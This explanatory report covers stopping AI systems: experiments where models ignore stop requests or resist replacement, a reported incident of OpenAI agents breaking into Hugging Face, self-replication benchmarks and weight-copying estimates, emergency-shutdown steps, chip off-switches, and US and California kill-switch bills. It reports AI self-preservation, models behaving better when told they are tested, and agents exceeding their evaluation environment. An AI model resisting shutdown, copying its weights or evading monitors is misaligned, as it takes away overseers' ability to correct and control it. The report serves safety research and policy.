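These overall ratings are a poor guide to how a model responds to a request to stop. Biyani and colleagues gave 19 models a plain, unsigned request to stop during each of 50 bug-fixing tasks. Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44% of the tasks, while Opus 5 always stopped. Sonnet 5 might have doubted that the request was genuine, so its result does not contradict the low risk rating. But the results show that two models released by the same company within a month of each other can respond very differently to the same request.

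### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would vary whether the task is finished, whether the instructions are clear, and whether another agent will take over, because the three explanations predict different results under these conditions.

| Situation | If the model values survival | If it wants to finish the task | If it is confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task unfinished, instructions conflict | Resists | Resists | May resist |
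| Task unfinished, shutdown clearly comes first | Resists | Resists if its zeal is strong enough | Stops |
| Another agent will finish the task, instructions conflict | Resists | Stops | May resist |
| Task finished | Resists | Stops | Stops |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results are evidence against a strong survival drive in the three models they tested, since those models stopped when the task was finished. The results do not show whether the models were confused or were eager to finish the task but would have obeyed a clear order to stop. Researchers could test this by pausing some runs and asking the model what its operators want. If it correctly answers that they want it to stop, but keeps working in otherwise identical runs without the question, confusion is an unlikely explanation.

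The experiment would also need signed requests, to remove doubts about who sent them. To check that the test can detect when a model values its own survival, it would need to include some models known to do so. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes making such models by training them on answers that treat their continued operation as worth preserving. In one conversation, a model trained this way and working as a university help-desk assistant argued for being kept running but did not refuse or deceive anyone, so researchers would also need models that act on the preference.

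The evidence that AI models act to preserve themselves is weak, and the question remains open. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same results in real use.

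### From one model to its successors

A strong drive to finish the task would be enough to cause trouble during self-improvement. Models in the maths test stopped readily once they had finished, but AI research has no natural end, and an automated researcher would nearly always have an experiment running. Developers also have commercial reasons to train agents to persist, as OpenAI did with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

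The results so far do not show that newer models are steadily harder to stop. In the test of 19 models, Kimi K2.6 failed to stop in 16% of tasks and its successor K3 in 4%, although the difference could be chance because each model had only 50 tasks. Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44%, so operators should not assume that progress will continue. When they retest each successor, they should use several kinds of requests and work.

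A model might resist some successors less than others. When Migliarini and colleagues described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system, Qwen3-30B's rate of self-favouring reversals fell by 9 percentage points, and by 17 points in the version that reasons at length. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 27%. A system might therefore cooperate when its operators replace it with its descendant, but object when they want to return to a different, safer line of models.

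Models could also resist shutdown more or less in tests than they would if they believed the stakes were real. Gemini may have resisted more than it would in real use because it suspected the shutdown was a puzzle. But telling the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was in an evaluation cut its resistance rate from 33.2% to 19.7%, so some models may look safer in tests than they are.

The largest gap in these experiments is that they mostly give a model a task and then interrupt it once. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would get a perfect score on their test if it manipulated its operators into never requesting a shutdown.

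## Stopping a running system and all its copies

Operators can stop a system without its cooperation by ending the programs that run it, disconnecting its machines or cutting their power. This becomes much harder when the system runs in several data centres, or when it may have copied itself to machines that the operators can't reach.

### Steps of an emergency shutdown

An emergency shutdown has seven steps, each with its own assumptions.

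| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Someone can tell a dangerous system from an ordinary fault in time to act |
| Decide to stop the system | Someone has the authority, and essential services can do without the system |
| Send the order | The order reaches the machines, and the system cannot block it |
| Halt the hardware | One operator controls all the machines, or several operators act together |
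| Find every copy | No copy of the weights is elsewhere, or people can trace the ones that are |
| Confirm that everything has stopped | The evidence does not come from records the system could alter |
| Keep the system off | Nobody restarts it before fixing the cause, and no successor continues its work |

If each of the seven steps works 95% of the time and failures are independent, all seven work about 70% of the time. If each works 90% of the time, all seven work about 48% of the time.

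In the Hugging Face case, staff did not act on an early alert, and OpenAI later restarted the evaluations before it had closed every route to the internet. Halting the hardware should have been easier, because OpenAI controlled the machines that ran its models.

Noticing includes working out who or what is responsible. In *Infinite Potential*, the US research organisation RAND describes one of its exercises, in which participants played senior officials advising the president during a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second round, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. The designers chose that delay, so it is not an estimate of how long attribution would take. But in their discussions, participants identified attribution as a key need, because the right international response depends on who launched the attack.

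The decision to shut down a system is hardest when many people rely on it. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes outages in November that affected email, air travel and banking. Officials said these were not a cyberattack. Switching off a model that banks and airlines depended on could cause similar disruption. Operators could keep an older model ready as a substitute, if they tested the changeover beforehand. An AI company has the same problem if its agents guard its networks and monitor its other agents, because shutting them all down removes part of its defences during an emergency.

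### How much can happen in nine days

OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. Such a delay is more serious the faster the system produces successors. The table counts improvement cycles, each ending when a successor starts work. It also shows when a regulator would have heard about the incident under two proposed reporting deadlines, if the company had reported as late as the law allowed.

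| Time since the attack began | Cycles of 90 days | Cycles of 9 days | Cycles of one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days: the developer identifies its agents | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |
| 11 days: it reports within 48 hours | 0.12 | 1.2 | 11 |
| 24 days: it reports within 15 days | 0.27 | 2.7 | 24 |

The 90-day column is closest to current practice, since initial training takes three months or more. At that pace, the developer would find the problem while the same generation was still running. With one-day cycles, the developer would be investigating a system nine generations out of date. If each cycle doubled the quality of the software, the latest system would be 512 times better than the one under investigation.

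If a self-improving model had already produced successors, an order to stop only that model would miss the systems that mattered. The order would also have to cover the successors, including any still in training, and people would need to know which systems those were. Successors trained on the model's data or with its code might also have inherited its fault.

Automatic shutdown would remove the time people take to decide, but not the time it takes to notice a problem. It would also respond to false alarms. If monitors check a million tasks a day and wrongly flag one in 100,000, an automatic rule would shut down the whole system ten times a day, and operators would soon switch the rule off. A more practical rule would pause only the flagged task, and shut down the whole system when several independent monitors agree.

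### Whether a system could copy itself

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and stores each in one byte. Sending a copy over a gigabit-per-second connection would take about two hours and 13 minutes, so nine days would be enough to send 97. Running a copy would take 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. That is below the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so a cluster that regulators did not monitor could hold one.

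A developer could slow the copying of a model's weights by limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them. At a megabit a second, copying them out would take three months. Sending text to users needs little capacity, but the limit would have to cover every route out, including ones the developer had overlooked.

*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into getting money and computing power, taking the weights, starting a copy on new machines and keeping it running there. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it had such a chance in nine groups. Models could rent cloud servers and take weights from weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that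 would last.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put success rates on its self-replication tests at 60%, up from 5% in 2023. It also said that an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a system would have to complete several steps in a row unnoticed. For example, a system with a 60% chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four about 13% of the time. But ten independent attempts would give it about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, unless a failed attempt alerted somebody.

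These results are old by the standards of the field. The July attack, which took place on real networks, is newer evidence about one component, breaking into other organisations' machines. But an agent can run code on someone else's server while its weights stay with the developer. In that case, halting the developer's machines stops the agent, although any programs it has left behind may keep running. The attack is therefore little evidence of whether the agents could have set up working copies of themselves elsewhere.

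A model can spread beyond its developer's control without escaping. Once a developer lets people download the model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, and no single operator can switch them all off. An emergency order could still stop the developer's own service, but stopping the other copies would require everyone running them to cooperate.

### Last resorts against a system that has spread

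If copies were running all over the internet, governments might consider much more destructive measures. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assessed three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. He assumed an AI that threatens people on a huge scale and can operate without human maintenance.

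One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Nobody can know the effect on data centres without trying it, since ordinary buildings provide some shielding. Covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses might take about 150 detonations. The pulses could also cripple the power and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for using this option could be met.

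Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies to spread and coordinate, but it would also disrupt finance, public safety and the control of infrastructure. The internet has few central points of failure, and much of its equipment is outside US control, so a shutdown would probably be incomplete. Even a complete one would leave existing copies running, and people would have to find and remove them without the internet.

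The third option is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power that the rogue system needs or to find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work, but it is highly speculative. A program restricted enough to stay under human control might be too restricted to defeat an opponent without those limits. But its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to scavenge for machines.

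Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective, so prevention is essential, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. The study leaves out local measures, such as isolating networks or cutting power to particular data centres, so it does not show that every response would fail. Vermeer thinks such measures would probably be better if people could identify specific targets. Their value depends on acting while there are still few targets.

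### Off-switches in chips and data centres

A data centre's operator can cut the power or close the network connections without going through the software running there. These controls have to be separate from the AI system, because agents that administer the network carrying a shutdown order may be able to block the order. A physical switch or a separate control network is therefore safer.

Chips could also contain a switch. In one design, a chip runs only while it holds a valid digital permit, which a manufacturer or regulator has to renew. The issuer can stop the chip by letting the permit expire. This avoids having to send an order to a machine that a hostile system controls, and it could stop chips whose location nobody knows.

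If permits last a week, a chip that renewed just before the emergency keeps running for nearly seven days, long enough for almost seven one-day improvement cycles. Hourly permits would stop chips sooner, but if the permit service failed for more than an hour, every chip that relied on it could stop. Hospitals and power companies might need exemptions, and a rogue system would then have a reason to seek out the exempt machines.

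Such switches would also have to be in most of the world's chips. Suppose manufacturers fit them to every new AI chip from a certain date, the total number of chips doubles each year and nobody retires old ones. Half of all chips would have switches after one year, and seven-eighths after three. But the old chips would remain in use without switches, and a single copy of a model might need only 13 of them. If a manufacturer refused to take part, even more chips would lack switches.

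The permit system also raises security objections. An attacker could steal the key that signs permits and keep forbidden chips running, or disable the permit service and stop legitimate ones. A government could use the switch to pressure a company or another country. Splitting control among several parties would make abuse harder, but they would take longer to agree in an emergency.

Current measures are much more modest. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. A location check could help people find the hardware a system was using but could not turn that hardware off.

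### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, a bill in the United States, would require companies to keep the means to stop their models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July. Lieu argues in Giella's report that AI now takes actions, such as financial transactions and cyber operations, so the government needs clear authority to shut down a system that goes wrong.

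The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. It covers a company if the company operates such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. According to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the revenue test will probably limit the bill mainly to major developers.

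Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from generating output, cut off users and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Department of Homeland Security would have to consider a graduated approach that starts with measures such as slowing the system, reducing its computing power or disabling one ability. It would also have to consider moving essential operations to a backup or an earlier version.

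DHS could issue an emergency order after finding a "covered incident". These incidents include sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding from a monitor, pursuing a goal the developer or operator did not intend, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the weights, confirm that it had complied and let DHS verify this. It could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but its request to DHS would not suspend the order.

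Violating the emergency provisions could cost a company up to $20 million a day in penalties, and other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. For a company that earned $500 million a year from the system, $20 million is about 15 days' revenue, but for one that earned $50 billion it is less than four hours' revenue and might not be much of a deterrent. The government could also go to court to enforce the law.

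The bill appears not to cover much of the Hugging Face attack. A covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in an evaluation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also points out that the attack used an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems offered to third parties. Both exclusions could be disputed. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part in the attack. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a set of 898 test tasks would seem to qualify.

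The draft bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Although press accounts connect the bill to the attack, the sponsors seem to have drafted it with other incidents in mind, which may explain the poor fit.

The gap is serious for self-improvement, because a company can use a model for research for months before selling it, or without ever selling it. The revenue test makes this worse because, read literally, it would exempt even a newly released model, which had earned nothing in the previous calendar year. DHS might treat a series of models as one product, and the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that. Unless DHS closed the gap, the law could cover last year's model but not its successor.

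As of 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed a kill switch among the ideas under discussion but found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Giella reports that in September the Senate blocked a similar bill from John Kennedy, a Republican. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but President Trump opposes measures that might hold back the industry and could veto them.

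### California's emergency orders

Under California's proposal, officials could order a developer to halt a model without waiting for a specified incident. According to UA.News, they could do so if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of people losing control. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, adds that the power is for cases where the developer can't or won't contain the system itself.

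An order would take effect immediately, without prior court review, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it temporarily. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate. CalMatters reports that developers of large systems would also have to show in advance that they could shut those systems down, and that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

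The shutdown power might not have changed much in July, because OpenAI was not refusing to contain its agents. For most of the nine days it did not know that they were responsible, and no regulator could have ordered it to stop an attack that neither had noticed. The requirement to demonstrate a shutdown could be more useful than the shutdown power if the test included finding every running copy as well as closing the public service.

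*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 included a kill switch. On 23 November 2026, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators don't return until 7 December, so they have about two weeks.

Congress could also restrict what California does. Broadband Breakfast reports that, as introduced, another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would let states keep stronger protections.

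### The case against kill-switch laws

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, thinks the debate is premature. Giella quotes him as saying that AI systems have not reached the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". Gates wants policymakers to concentrate on mandatory monitoring. The July agents did take over computers, but OpenAI could still stop them once it knew what they were doing, so the incident does not refute him.

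He is probably right that monitoring is more urgent. Better monitoring could have shortened the nine days, while a legal power to order a shutdown would not have. But developers have to build and test an off-switch before they need it, and monitoring helps little if nobody can act on the warnings.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) points to the risk for companies that depend on a model the government shuts down. Graduated orders and tested backups would reduce the disruption, though a backup with the same fault as the original would also have to be shut down. TechTarget notes that developers may find a kill switch hard to implement.

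A government could also misuse the power against a company it disliked, or act on weak evidence. Both proposals provide the usual protection, court review, but neither makes DHS or the state wait for a judge first, since the delay could defeat the purpose of an emergency order. The faster a system can improve or spread, the stronger the case for acting before anyone has checked the evidence, and the more damage a mistaken or abusive order could do before a court overturned it.
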